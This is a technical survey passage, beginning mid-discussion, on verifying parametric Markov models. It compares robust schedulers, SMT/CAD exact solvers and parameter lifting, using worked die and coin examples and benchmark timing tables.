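The two bets illustrate the difference. Suppose p lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and we must win with probability at least 0.35. The better bet for each p always achieves this. But "two heads" wins with probability only 0.16 at p = 0.4, and "one tail" with only 0.20 at p = 0.8, so neither bet is robust.

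Dividing the region no longer helps in the same way, because having a robust scheduler for each part does not guarantee one for the whole. Between 0.4 and 0.6, "one tail" wins with probability at least 0.4. Between 0.6 and 0.8, "two heads" wins with probability at least 0.36. Each half has a robust bet, but the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.8 has none. However, if no scheduler works throughout some part of a region, none works throughout the whole.

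Randomness can now help as well. If we choose between the bets by tossing a separate, fair coin, we win with probability (p² + 1−p)/2. This is never below 0.375, so the random choice meets the requirement although neither bet does so on its own. The mixture protects us against the values of p at which one bet does badly. If the parameters were known, the better bet would always be at least as good as a mixture.

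Memory can also help, as Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova show with a small example. In terms of coins, the scheduler sees one toss and then bets on the next toss of the same coin. Always betting on heads wins with probability p, and always betting on tails wins with probability 1−p. Betting on the side that has just come up wins with probability p² + (1−p)², which is at least 1/2 for every p. Memory helps because heads on the first toss is evidence that p is large. When p is known, the first toss adds no useful information, which is why memoryless schedulers were enough before. The scheduler with memory is still not dominant, since at p = 0.9 it wins with probability 0.82, while always betting on heads wins with probability 0.9.

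If a probability distribution over the parameters is available, we can look for the scheduler with the best average reachability probability. Arming and colleagues do this by translating the problem into a partially observable MDP, a model in which the scheduler observes only part of the state. Each state of the new model combines a state of the original model with a parameter value. The value stays fixed during a run and is hidden, so the scheduler can infer information about it only from the run so far.

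In the example with one observed toss, if all values of p are equally likely, the scheduler with memory wins with probability 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for either fixed bet. Watching more tosses before betting improves this average. With ten equally spaced values of p from 0 to 1, the average winning probability rises from 0.704 after one toss to 0.762 for the longest runs that Arming and colleagues tested. A scheduler that knew p would achieve 0.778.

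The translation multiplies the number of states by the number of combinations of parameter values. For a robot on a grid with 10 states and two parameters, ten values for each parameter give 1,000 states. For the consensus protocol, five parameter values turn 273 states into 1,365. In both cases the running time grew exponentially with the number of steps considered, and an exact method was too slow. A good average also does not guarantee a good result for the worst parameter value.

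The theory of robust MDPs deals with the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the problem as a game in which the first player chooses a scheduler and an opponent picks the unknown probabilities from a given set. The scheduler may react to the run so far, but the opponent cannot change the probabilities over time.

The problem becomes much easier if the unknown probabilities in different states are independent. An efficient iterative method then finds an optimal robust scheduler, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) explains. Several schedulers may be equally good in the worst case but differ when the probabilities are more favourable, so the paper adds a tie-breaking rule that takes these other cases into account with little extra computation.

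Parametric models usually violate the independence condition, because the same parameter occurs in several states. Letting each occurrence vary separately would have the same drawback as an interval model. In the example with one observed toss, the opponent could give the second toss a different bias from the first, so the first toss would give the scheduler no information about the second.

Some research keeps the connections but considers only memoryless schedulers. Winkler and colleagues do so because these are easier to understand and implement. They prove that, even with this restriction, deciding whether a robust scheduler exists is NP-hard for models with a single parameter and no loops. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) also considers memoryless schedulers, and uses controllable parameters for the scheduler and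 uncontrollable ones for the environment.

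## Deciding whole regions with exact solvers

Exact solvers can prove that a whole region of parameter values meets a requirement, which testing individual values cannot do. They search the region for a value that violates the requirement, and if none exists, they can prove it.

### Searching for a violation

"Every value in the region meets the requirement" means the same as "no value in the region violates it". The die violates the requirement that "two" has probability at least 1/8 exactly when 8p(1−q)(1−p) < 1−pq. To verify the box in which p and q both lie between 2/5 and 3/5, we ask an SMT solver whether there are real numbers p and q with

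2/5 ≤ p ≤ 3/5, 2/5 ≤ q ≤ 3/5 and 8p(1−q)(1−p) < 1−pq.

The box contains no violations, so it is accepting. In the mixed box from the first section, where p lies between 2/5 and 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 7/10, the solver finds a violation, so that box is not accepting. One such violation is p = 2/5 and q = 7/10, where the two sides are 0.576 and 0.72. A second query, with ≥ in place of <, shows that the box is not rejecting either.

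Deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities is a problem in the existential theory of the reals (ETR). Known algorithms can solve every such problem, given enough time and memory.

The queries in this section assume that all values in the region are graph-preserving. For transition probabilities such as p and 1−p, we can check this from the ends of the intervals. If the probabilities are complicated polynomials, we need another query to find whether any value in the region makes a transition's probability zero. Junges and colleagues point out that this check can be as hard as any problem in ETR.

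### Two ways to write the query

The query above uses the solution function. We can also skip state elimination and give the solver the original equations for the states:

- x0 = p·x1
- x1 = q·x3 + (1−q)·x4
- x3 = p·x1
- x4 = 1−p
- x0 < 1/8

together with the bounds on p and q. This version has six unknowns, because the solver has to find the state probabilities as well as the parameters, but no term has a degree above 2. The version with the solution function has only two unknowns and degree 3.

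Both versions always give the same verdict, but they are hard to solve for different reasons. The equation system needs one variable for every state and one for every parameter, and models often have thousands of states. The solution function needs variables only for the parameters, but we have to compute it first, and it may have thousands of terms and a degree in the hundreds. We can also compromise by eliminating only some states. Eliminating s3 and s4 from the die, for example, leaves the equations x0 = p·x1 and x1 = pq·x1 + (1−q)(1−p), which have four unknowns (x0, x1, p and q).

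### Letting the solver choose the scheduler

For a parametric MDP, the query must also cover the choice of actions. Suppose the cloud service admits a request with probability p between 0.7 and 0.8 and must recover it with probability at least 0.35. Let x be the probability of recovery before admission and y the probability of recovery after admission. Then x = p·y, and y is 0.40 + 0.42x if the service repairs and 0.42 + 0.12x if it migrates.

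If every scheduler has to meet the requirement, a violation consists of a parameter value and a scheduler that fails there. The solver may pick both, so we connect the actions with "or":

x = p·y and (y = 0.40 + 0.42x or y = 0.42 + 0.12x) and x < 0.35.

One solution is p = 0.7 with migration, where x is about 0.321. The region is therefore not accepting under this reading.

If one good scheduler is enough, a violation is a parameter value at which all schedulers fail. Junges and colleagues express "all schedulers" without listing them, by borrowing from the linear programs for ordinary MDPs. They replace the equations with inequalities and connect the actions with "and". For a requirement of the form "at least", this gives

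x ≥ p·y and y ≥ 0.40 + 0.42x and y ≥ 0.42 + 0.12x and x < 0.35.

The first three inequalities force x to be at least the highest probability any scheduler attains. Here the first two alone imply x ≥ 0.40p/(1−0.42p), which is at least 0.397 in this region. The query has no solution, so the region is accepting. For an "at most" requirement, the inequalities are reversed.

The solver can also decide regions in which the best scheduler changes. In the example with two bets on a coin, splitting by schedulers left the box around p ≈ 0.618 undecided. The solver can decide it because if neither bet won with probability at least 0.35, we would have p² < 0.35 and 1−p < 0.35, so p would have to be both below 0.592 and above 0.65.

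We could also write these queries with solution functions, but we would need a separate function for every scheduler. The other version needs only one equation or inequality for each action in each state.

The equations can produce false alarms if a scheduler can loop forever without reaching the target or a dead end. Take the state from the previous section where one action returns to the same state and the other reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails. No scheduler reaches the target with probability above 1/2. But the looping action gives the equation x = x, so the solver can set x to 0.9 and report a violation of "at most 0.6". The encodings by Junges and colleagues do not exclude this case. A result of "no violation" is still reliable, because the true probabilities always satisfy the equations. A reported violation needs to be checked by inserting the parameter values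 and analysing the resulting ordinary MDP.

### How the solvers work

An SMT solver combines two programs. The first handles the logical structure, such as the "or" between repair and migration, and selects which of the equations and inequalities should hold. The second, the theory solver, checks whether any real numbers satisfy them all. If none do, the first program rules out that combination and selects another. The query for a Markov chain has no "or", so the theory solver does nearly all the computation.

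The classic complete method for the theory solver is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). It divides the space of all unknowns into finitely many cells within which no polynomial in the query changes sign, so testing one point per cell decides the query. CAD finds the cells by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. In the die, the border between passing and failing values is the curve 8p(1−q)(1−p) = 1−pq. Eliminating q means finding the values of p at which the arrangement along the q-axis changes, for instance where the curve crosses the upper edge of the box, q = 3/5. Substituting q = 3/5 gives 16p² − 19p + 5 = 0, so the curve crosses this edge at p ≈ 0.394 and p ≈ 0.794. It crosses the line q = 2/5 at p = 1/4 and p = 5/6.

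None of these values lies between 2/5 and 3/5, so the curve passes either above or below the whole box. At p = 1/2 the curve is at q = 2/3, so it passes above. The complete decomposition of the plane has 107 cells, but only nine of them belong to the box.

Newer methods try to avoid building the other cells. The solver Z3 uses an algorithm by Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura that, according to *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints* (2019), draws on CAD theory without producing a full decomposition. Such a solver picks a value for one unknown, say p = 1/2. A violation would then need q > 2/3, but q is at most 3/5 in the box. Instead of trying p = 0.51 next, the solver computes the range of p over which this conflict persists, here 0.394 to 0.794. That range covers every p in the box, so one test value is enough to rule out a violation anywhere in the box.

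*Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020) develops a related method that collects such intervals until they cover every possible value of the unknown. Working out how far a conflict extends takes a lot of computation, and *More is Less* (2025) proposes to speed up this step by adding polynomials.

The running time rises steeply with the number of unknowns because each elimination can produce a new polynomial from every polynomial and from every pair of them. Ten polynomials can become 55, then 1,540, then more than a million. The degrees grow too. Two polynomials of degree d can produce one of degree d², so three eliminations can raise the degree from 3 to 9, then 81, then 6,561. The running time of a full CAD is therefore doubly exponential, meaning that the number of unknowns appears in an exponent of an exponent. No method of building the decomposition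 can avoid this in general, because for some inputs the answer itself contains a doubly exponential number of symbols.

Solvers often try faster methods first, such as interval arithmetic, which bounds each side of an inequality separately. In the box from 2/5 to 3/5, 8p(1−q)(1−p) is at least 8 · 0.4³ = 0.512, and 1−pq is at most 0.84. These bounds are too loose to exclude a violation. In the smaller box from 0.48 to 0.52, they become 0.885 and 0.770, which do exclude one. The larger box could be split into smaller pieces, but they would have to be tiny near the corner p = 2/5, q = 3/5, where the two sides are 0.768 and 0.760. If the two sides were equal somewhere in the box, the splitting would never end. Interval arithmetic is therefore incomplete, and a solver that must give a definite answer has to switch to an algebraic method when it fails.

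### Which version is faster

Junges and colleagues tested both versions with Z3 and a limit of two minutes per region. One test checked whether the expected recovery time of Herman's protocol with seven processes is at least 5 in each of six intervals. With the full equation system, Z3 decided five of them in 12 to 53 seconds and timed out on the interval from 0.80 to 0.90. With the solution function, it timed out on all six.

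The order reversed for a NAND circuit with 178 states, two parameters and a threshold of 0.3:

| First parameter | Second parameter | Verdict | Full equations | Solution function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.70 to 0.90 | accepting | 16.20 s | 0.16 s |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.99 | mixed | 19.41 s | 0.04 s |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.70 | accepting | 45.61 s | 0.13 s |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 0.75 to 0.90 | accepting | 4.58 s | 0.12 s |
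| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.40 to 0.50 | rejecting | 19.82 s | 0.08 s |

The sizes of the two models and their solution functions may explain this. Merging equivalent states leaves only 16 states in the Herman model, so its equation system is small, but its solution function has a denominator of degree 30. The NAND model still has 125 states after merging, but its solution function is a polynomial of degree 10 with 32 terms.

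A solver can handle over a hundred unknowns, which is surprising given the doubly exponential complexity. This may be partly because nearly all of these unknowns come with an equation. *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* notes that the double exponent shrinks as the number of equations in the input grows.

The timeouts on Herman's protocol are harder to explain. With a single parameter, the question is only whether a polynomial of degree about 30 changes sign in an interval. Jacques Sturm's 1829 method can settle this with a chain of polynomial divisions. The timeouts therefore probably reflect how the query was posed to Z3 or how Z3 handled it, rather than the difficulty of the problem. PROPhESY, the toolbox used in these tests, introduces an extra variable for the value of the function so that it can switch easily between testing for acceptance and rejection.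 This turns a problem with one unknown into one with two. The tests also used Z3 4.8.4, and newer solvers may do better.

### Dividing up the parameter space

Verification starts from a given region, so a program that maps the whole parameter space has to propose regions itself. The simplest procedure tests the whole space and, if it is mixed, halves it along every parameter and repeats the test on each piece. For the die with a threshold of 1/8, the first split gives four boxes, all mixed. The second gives 16, of which three are accepting, five rejecting and eight mixed.

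This procedure wastes many queries, since it has to call the solver twice to find out that a box is mixed. Dehnert, Junges and colleagues, in *PROPhESY*, the 2015 paper that introduced the toolbox, describe a better loop:

1. Compute the probability at a coarse selection of parameter values, then add more points between neighbours of which one passes and the other fails.
2. Propose a box that contains only passing or only failing points.
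3. Ask the solver whether the whole box passes or fails accordingly.
4. If it does, add the box to the map. If the solver finds a counterexample, keep it as a new point and propose a smaller box.
5. Stop when the map covers a chosen share of the parameter space.

If a box contains both a passing point and a failing point, it is mixed, and no solver call is needed. The solver's counterexamples are useful because they tend to appear where the sampling was too coarse. In one run on the die with a threshold of 3/20, the program proposed a large box as rejecting, and the solver found a passing point in it near p = 0.45 and q = 0.52. If the solver runs out of time, the box remains undecided, and the program can only try smaller pieces.

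There are two main ways to propose boxes. One keeps halving boxes until none contains both passing and failing points. The other starts at a corner of the parameter space and grows the largest box that contains only one kind of point. Large boxes cover the space quickly if the solver confirms them, but it confirms them less often. Growing from corners needs halving as a fallback. At a threshold of 3/20, for example, all four corners of the die's square lie in the rejecting part, so no box grown from them would be accepting.

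Successive queries differ only in their boxes, so PROPhESY keeps the model's constraints in the solver's memory and replaces only the bounds. The 2015 version could handle at most two parameters. On the retransmission protocol, it covered over 97% of the parameter space after 80 rounds.

Junges and colleagues later gave the loop an hour per model:

| Model | Parameters | Full equations | Solution function |
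|---|---|---|---|
| Herman, 3 processes | 1 | 98% in 70 s | 98% in 0.2 s |
| Herman, 5 processes | 1 | 98% in 1.3 s | 98% in 11 s |
| Herman, 9 processes | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| NAND, 178 states | 2 | 28% | 98% in 358 s |
| HECS, 129 states | 2 | 47% | nothing |
| Network scheduling, 52 states | 8 | nothing | 32% |

Neither version is reliably better, and both fail on models that are small for state elimination. On the NAND model with 154,942 states, whose function takes only 15 seconds to compute, neither version covered any measurable area within the hour. The next section covers parameter lifting, which gives up exactness to handle larger models.

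### Why some boxes stay undecided

Even a perfect solver could not complete the map, because boxes cannot fill the space up to a curved border. A box that the border crosses is mixed, and so is at least one of its pieces after every split. For the die with a threshold of 1/8, repeated halving gives:

| Rounds | Side of a box | Mixed boxes | Undecided area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 100% |
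| 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 16 | 25% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 34 | 13% |

Each round roughly doubles the number of mixed boxes and halves their total area. It takes two more rounds to cover 95%. The procedure can finish only if the accepting and rejecting parts consist of finitely many boxes. Otherwise, if it always splits the largest remaining box first, the coverage approaches 100% without reaching it. We can stop at any time, and every box on the map is still correct.

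The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters, because halving the range of each of n parameters splits one box into 2ⁿ boxes. This gives 4 boxes for the die, 256 for the network model with eight parameters, and about 4.5 · 10^15 for the one with 52. At a tenth of a second per box, a single round for the 52-parameter model would take about 14 million years.

Splitting along one parameter at a time postpones the explosion in the number of boxes, because each split produces only two. But most of these boxes are still mixed, so the solver or the sampling has to check many intermediate boxes that can't be decided as a whole, and halving every side once still takes 52 levels of splitting.

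A fixed coverage target also becomes much harder to meet as the number of parameters grows. A box that leaves out 5% at each end of every parameter's range covers 81% of the parameter space with two parameters, but only 0.4% with 52.

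## Parameter lifting: bounding a region without the function

Parameter lifting bounds the reachability probability over a whole box of parameter values by solving an ordinary MDP. It needs neither the solution function nor a solver for non-linear equations. Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*. If the bounds are too loose to decide a box, we have to split it and try again.

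### From parameters to actions

Suppose that in the die p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.2 and 0.5, and we want to know whether "two" always has probability at least 1/8. The difficulty is again p, since a high value helps at s0 and s3 but hurts at s4. Lifting gets around the conflict in four steps:

1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there. The die now has three separate copies of p, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and one copy of q.
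2. Consider only the two ends of each copy's interval. Since each copy occurs at a single state, the probability is monotone in it, so no value inside the interval can beat both ends.
3. Replace each copy with a choice between two actions, one for each end. The result is an MDP without parameters.
4. Compute the lowest and highest reachability probabilities of this MDP with a standard method.

These are the actions for the die. With the remaining probability at s0, s3 and s4, "two" becomes impossible.

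| State | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | to s1 with 0.4 | to s1 with 0.6 |
| s1 | to s3 with 0.2, to s4 with 0.8 | to s3 with 0.5, to s4 with 0.5 |
| s3 | to s1 with 0.4 | to s1 with 0.6 |
| s4 | to "two" with 0.6 | to "two" with 0.4 |

A scheduler minimizes the probability of "two" by picking the low end at s0 and s3 and the high end at s1 and s4. The probability from s1 is then 0.5 · 0.4/(1 − 0.5 · 0.4) = 0.25, and the probability from s0 is 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.1. The opposite choices give the highest probability, about 0.327.

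The true range in this box is about 0.150 to 0.223, so the box is accepting. But the lower bound of 0.1 is below 1/8 and the upper bound is above it, so lifting can't decide the box. The scheduler behind the lower bound uses p = 0.4 at s0 and s3 but p = 0.6 at s4, which no single coin can do. Halving the interval for p reduces this freedom:

| Range of p | Lifted bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
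| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.100 to 0.327 | 0.150 to 0.223 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.267 | 0.150 to 0.222 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.133 to 0.273 | 0.167 to 0.223 |

Both halves now have a lower bound of at least 1/8, so both are accepting, and so is the original box. In the first half, the bound equals the threshold exactly, so even a tiny rounding error could change the classification. The implementation that Junges and colleagues describe therefore uses fast floating-point arithmetic only for a first result. Before it classifies a box, it solves the MDP again with exact fractions, starting from a guess based on the first result.

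### Why the bounds are sound

The proof assumes that the box is closed, that all its values are graph-preserving, and that the transition probabilities are linear in each parameter. Products of different parameters, such as pq, are allowed, but p² is not.

Introducing copies cannot narrow the range of possible probabilities. If all copies of each parameter have the same value, the chain behaves exactly like the original, so every chain in the box is still available, along with others in which the copies differ. The highest probability with copies is therefore at least the true highest, and the lowest is at most the true lowest.

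Some choice of values for the copies gives the highest probability, because the probability is a continuous function on a closed box. If a copy lies strictly between its ends, we hold the others fixed. As an earlier section showed, the probability then has the form (a + bp)/(c + dp) and is monotone in this copy, so we can move the copy to one of its ends without lowering the probability. Repeating this for each copy puts all of them at an end. The same argument works for the lowest probability.

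Each choice of interval endpoints for the parameter copies corresponds to one memoryless scheduler of the MDP. The MDP's lowest and highest probabilities therefore bound every probability in the box. If the requirement is that the probability be at least some threshold, the box is accepting when the lower bound reaches the threshold and rejecting when the upper bound is below it. Otherwise, the box may be mixed or the bounds may be too loose, and we can't tell which from the bounds alone.

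More directly, tossing a coin with p = 0.45 is equivalent to tossing a coin with p = 0.4 three quarters of the time and one with p = 0.6 otherwise. A scheduler can reproduce this by randomising between the two actions with the same probabilities at every state where p occurs. Randomising never does better than the best fixed choice in an ordinary MDP, so the bounds also cover p = 0.45.

The argument depends on linearity. If a transition has probability p(1−p), both ends of the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 give 0.24, but p = 0.5 gives 0.25, which no mixture of the ends can produce. We can restore linearity by adding a state and splitting the transition into two steps, with probabilities p and 1−p. But each step then gets its own copy of p, and the upper bound rises to 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36.

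The box must be graph-preserving, which excludes the values 0 and 1 for most models, and closed, which rules out the open interval between them. Quatmann and colleagues therefore let each parameter range from 0.00001 to 0.99999 in their experiments. Lifting also bounds expected costs if the process reaches the target with probability 1 throughout the box and the costs satisfy similar conditions.

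### When the bounds are loose

If the scheduler picks the same end of each parameter's interval at every state, its choices correspond to a corner of the box, and the bound is exact. If that corner fails the requirement, it is a counterexample. The bound is loose when the scheduler picks different ends of the same parameter's interval at different states, as it does at s0 and s4 in the die.

The error can build up when a parameter occurs at many states. Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability p has to come up heads and then tails, ten times in a row. The probability is (p(1−p))^10, which is highest at p = 1/2. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, lifting sets p to 0.6 for every head and to 0.4 for every tail, so each round contributes a factor of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of at most 0.25. Over ten rounds, this makes the upper bound about 38 times the true maximum. With p between 0.45 and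 0.55, the bound is still almost seven times the true maximum.

Splitting the region helps because choosing different ends of an interval matters less when the ends are close together. If p in the die ranges from 0.4 to 0.4 + w, with w at most 0.2, and q still goes up to 0.5, the lifted lower bound is 0.15 − w/4, while the true minimum is 0.15. The error is w/4, so halving the interval for p halves the error.

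Which parameter we split also matters. The parameter q affects "two" only at s1, so its copy can't conflict with any other. Even if we fix q at 0.5, the lower bound for p between 0.4 and 0.6 is still 0.1. A program can detect this conflict over p from the scheduler's choices and use them to decide where to split.

If the requirement were "at least 0.15", splitting would never finish. The box is still accepting, but the leftmost piece has a lower bound of 0.15 − w/4, which is below 0.15 however small the piece is. Heck and colleagues note that this can happen when the threshold equals the best value in the region. An exact solver does not have this problem, at least in theory.

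### Parametric MDPs as games

A parametric MDP already contains choices of action, and lifting adds choices of parameter values. If a requirement must hold for every scheduler, we need the worst case over both kinds of choice. A single scheduler can then make both, so the result is again an ordinary MDP.

If the property needs to hold under only one scheduler, the lifted model is a stochastic game in which one player picks the actions and the opponent picks an end of each parameter's interval. Standard methods can also solve such games, although the theoretical complexity is higher than for MDPs.

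For the two bets from the section on schedulers, with p between 0.4 and 0.8 and a required winning probability of 0.35, the value of the game is only 0.2, because the second player can choose p = 0.4 against "two heads" and p = 0.8 against "one tail". Yet for each p in this range, the better bet meets the requirement.

The bound is loose here because the first player has to find one bet that works for the whole interval. The copies don't cause the looseness, since the second player uses the same p for both tosses. Splitting the interval at p = 0.6 solves the problem, because "one tail" works throughout the lower half and "two heads" works throughout the upper.

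Lifting needs only a scheduler that meets the requirement throughout the box, whereas the method of Hahn, Han and Zhang needs one that is optimal throughout it. Lifting therefore still works around p ≈ 0.618, where the better bet changes. In the upper half, "two heads" meets the requirement even below 0.618, where the other bet is better.

### Speed and number of parameters

Quatmann and colleagues tested lifting on 24 parametric Markov chains and MDPs, allowing one hour for each. The program tried to classify 95% of the parameter space, splitting every undecided box along all parameters, and succeeded on 21 models. PRISM, which used the method of Hahn, Han and Zhang, gave a correct result within the hour for only two, even though it checked inequalities only at selected points. On one of these two, a small consensus protocol, PRISM's fastest configuration gave a wrong answer.

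The table shows some of the results for lifting, with the faster of two runs, with and without merging equivalent states:

| Model | States | Parameters | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | 45,421,597 | 2 | 119 | 2,935 s |
| NAND multiplexing | 865,592 | 2 | 360 | 735 s |
| Retransmission, expected cost | 331,784 | 2 | 195 | 417 s |
| Retransmission, expected cost | 1,304 | 4 | 1,251,220 | 1,597 s |
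| Semi-autonomous vehicle (MDP) | 379 | 2 | 162 | under 1 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle (MDP) | 379 | 4 | 621,175 | 917 s |

Merging reduces the Crowds model from 45 million states to 120, which makes it easier to analyse. The NAND result is more impressive because the program analysed that model without merging.

The two vehicle models have the same number of states and transitions, but going from two to four parameters multiplied the number of boxes by almost 4,000. The number of parameters has little effect on the time for a single box unless many of them occur at the same state, because a state with k parameters needs 2^k actions, one for each combination of their lower and upper bounds.

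Checking many boxes takes little computation because the lifted model has the same structure for every box. A program can build the model once, remove all states whose transitions have constant probabilities, and then change only the remaining transition probabilities for each new box.

In a second test, Quatmann and colleagues checked 625 boxes of equal size for each of eight models, without splitting. Lifting decided about 90 to 97% of the boxes for models with two parameters and about 59 to 90% for models with four. Values at the corners showed that most of the undecided boxes were mixed, so no method could have decided them as a whole. Loose bounds could have left at most about 5% of the boxes undecided.

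### Comparison with exact solvers

Junges and colleagues compared lifting with Z3 on the regions from the previous section. Lifting took about 0.01 seconds per region, while Z3 often needed 10 to 50 seconds with the full equations. For Herman's protocol with seven processes, lifting decided four of the six intervals, including the one from 0.80 to 0.90, on which Z3 had run out of time. For the NAND circuit, it decided two of the five boxes. It left five regions open across the two models. Two were mixed, and the other three were accepting or rejecting but too close to the threshold for the loose bounds to decide.

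They also used each method to map the whole parameter space. The table shows the share covered after at most an hour:

| Model | States | Parameters | Lifting | Better exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission (MDP) | 1,439 | 2 | 99% | 20% |
| Retransmission (MDP) | 20,639 | 2 | 97% | nothing |
| Retransmission (MDP) | 2,801 | 2 | 99% | 3% |
| Retransmission (MDP) | 40,721 | 2 | 87% | nothing |
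| NAND multiplexing | 1,697,732 | 2 | 99% | nothing |
| Herman, 5 processes | 33 | 1 | 66% | 99% |
| Herman, 9 processes | 513 | 1 | 56% | nothing |
| Network scheduling | 52 | 8 | 12% | 32% |

For the NAND model, lifting covered 98% of the parameter space in 31 minutes, whereas computing the solution function alone took 51 minutes in the fastest configuration. For the retransmission protocol, model size matters less than one might expect. Lifting covered half of the parameter space within a second in all four cases, although it never reached 90% coverage for the largest model.

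Lifting fails most clearly on Herman's protocol with five processes. It covered 64% of the parameter space within milliseconds but only 2% more in the rest of the hour, while the exact solvers covered at least 99% within 15 seconds. Lifting does poorly here because every process uses the same parameter, so the parameter's copies can conflict at many states.

But loose bounds are unlikely to be the whole explanation. With a single parameter, repeated halving should soon make the bounds tight enough except very close to the border. Heck and colleagues later used lifting to prove a bound on the expected recovery time in a model of the same protocol with five processes, for all p from 0.1 to 0.9. The bound was within 0.00001 of the best value they had found, and the proof needed 3,993 boxes but took only about half a second. The earlier standstill may therefore have come more from how PROPhESY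 chose its boxes, or from the exact calculations that confirmed each verdict.

Lifting and the exact solvers fail on different models, so Junges and colleagues recommend keeping the solvers as a fallback. A program can try lifting first and call a solver only for boxes still undecided after some splitting.

### Using monotonicity

Monotonicity shrinks the region we have to search, so we never need to split along a monotone parameter. Deciding monotonicity is hard in general, so Spel and colleagues use a test that takes little computation but doesn't always give an answer.

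Where possible, the test ranks the states by their probability of reaching the target, without calculating these probabilities. It uses the fact that a state's probability is an average of its successors' probabilities, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. In the die, s3 leads to s1 or to "one", from which "two" is impossible, so s3 can't rank above s1. The probability from s1 is an average of those from s3 and s4, so s4 can't rank below s1. The order is therefore s3 ≤ s1 ≤ s4 for all graph-preserving values of p and q.

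Raising q moves probability at s1 from s4 to s3, which is less likely to reach "two". Since q affects no other state's transitions, the probability of "two" falls as q rises. Raising p has opposite effects at different states, so the test returns "unknown".

The function can be monotone even when the test returns "unknown". If p lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of "two" rises with p for every value of q, because the derivative has the same sign as 1 − 2p + p²q. The test misses this because it doesn't compare the gains at s0 and s3 with the loss at s4.

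In larger models, the graph may not show which of two states ranks higher. The algorithm then assumes an order, continues, and tries to prove the assumption separately. Spel and colleagues found that the test automatically detected monotonicity in several benchmarks from the literature, and that using it could make parameter synthesis up to ten times faster.

Lifting can help rank the states because it gives bounds for every state, not only the start. In the box with p between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.2 and 0.5, the probability is at most 0.327 from s3 and at least 0.4 from s4, so it is higher from s4 throughout the box.

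Junges and colleagues report that Spel, Junges and Katoen integrated monotonicity checks into the splitting loop in 2021 to find a parameter value whose probability is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible. For the die, p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 give 0.222, and the upper bounds after one split show that no value in the box gives more than 0.273. Further splits narrow this gap until it is smaller than ε. According to Jansen and colleagues, the method does not require all parameters to be monotone or monotonicity to be established beforehand.

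Engelen and colleagues found in their experiments that both lifting and the monotonicity test run faster after merging states that always have the same probability of reaching the target. In the die, s0 and s3 are such a pair, because each leads to s1 with probability p and otherwise to a state from which "two" cannot be reached.

### Lifting with intervals

In 2025, Heck and colleagues published a more general version of lifting that replaces the MDP with an interval Markov chain. Each transition gets the range of values that its probability can take in the box, and the program picks the best or worst combination at each state, provided that the probabilities add up to 1. For the die, this gives the same bounds as before, but the new version drops most of the old conditions:

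- Transition probabilities can be any polynomials. For p(1−p) with p between 0.4 and 0.6, the program simply uses the range from 0.24 to 0.25.
- Parameters can take the values 0 and 1. If the process might then stay in a group of states for ever, the program merges the group into one state and adds a transition to a dead end.
- A box can contain values that don't form a valid Markov chain, such as five probabilities of 0.9 at one state. The program ignores them.
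- Some parameters can be restricted to whole numbers, for example to represent a choice between two designs.

The last extension can check many designs together. One test used 16 yes-or-no parameters for the structure of a power controller, which gives 65,536 designs, and two ordinary parameters for the arrival of data packets. The program proved a bound for all the designs in 0.62 seconds with 128 boxes, while checking each design separately took 699 seconds.

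Intervals also help when many parameters occur at one state. With 22 parameters, the original method needed about 4 million actions and took 126 seconds, and with 23 it ran out of memory. The interval version handled up to 31 parameters in under a second. On models that both versions support, the interval version takes 1.46 times as long on average.

### Merging steps that share a parameter

Allowing arbitrary polynomials also lets one tighten the bounds before splitting. For the chain in the first section, whose only path to the target has probability p(1−p)q with q at most 0.7, treating every transition separately gave an upper bound of 0.294. Heck and colleagues merge the two transitions that depend on p into one with probability p(1−p), which is at most 0.25. The bound then becomes 0.25 · 0.7 = 0.175, the exact maximum. Proving that the probability is below 0.2 takes at least six checks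 on the original chain and one on the merged chain.

Their algorithm, the big-step transformation, also reorders some steps. In one of their examples, a commuter takes the bike with probability p and otherwise the bus. The bike is on time only if the wind is favourable, which happens half the time, while the bus is on time with probability 0.4 in any wind. If the wind comes first in the model, lifting allows the bus in good wind and the bike in bad wind, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. If the choice of transport comes first, p occurs only once, and the lower bound is the true minimum of 0.4.

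The algorithm never changes the order of two different parameters, because doing so can make the bounds worse. It merges only steps that depend on the same parameter and have no loops among them. It would not help with the die, where a toss of the second coin always separates two tosses of the first. Eliminating all the states would give exact bounds for any model, but the result would be the solution function, which lifting is meant to avoid.

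To test the transformation, Heck and colleagues first searched for the best parameter value with gradient descent, then had the program try to prove that no value in the region was better by more than 0.00001. The limits were one hour and 32 GB of memory.

| Model | Parameters | Without merging steps | With merging steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| nrp | 100 | no result | 1 box, 1 s |
| refuel | 18 | 2,288,977 boxes, 256 s | 1 box, 0.02 s |
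| Herman, 9 processes | 1 | 54,551 boxes, 302 s | 18,971 boxes, 117 s |
| NAND multiplexing | 2 | 131,069 boxes, 865 s | 117 boxes, 982 s |
| Retransmission | 4 | no result | no result |
| maze2 | 15 | no result | no result |

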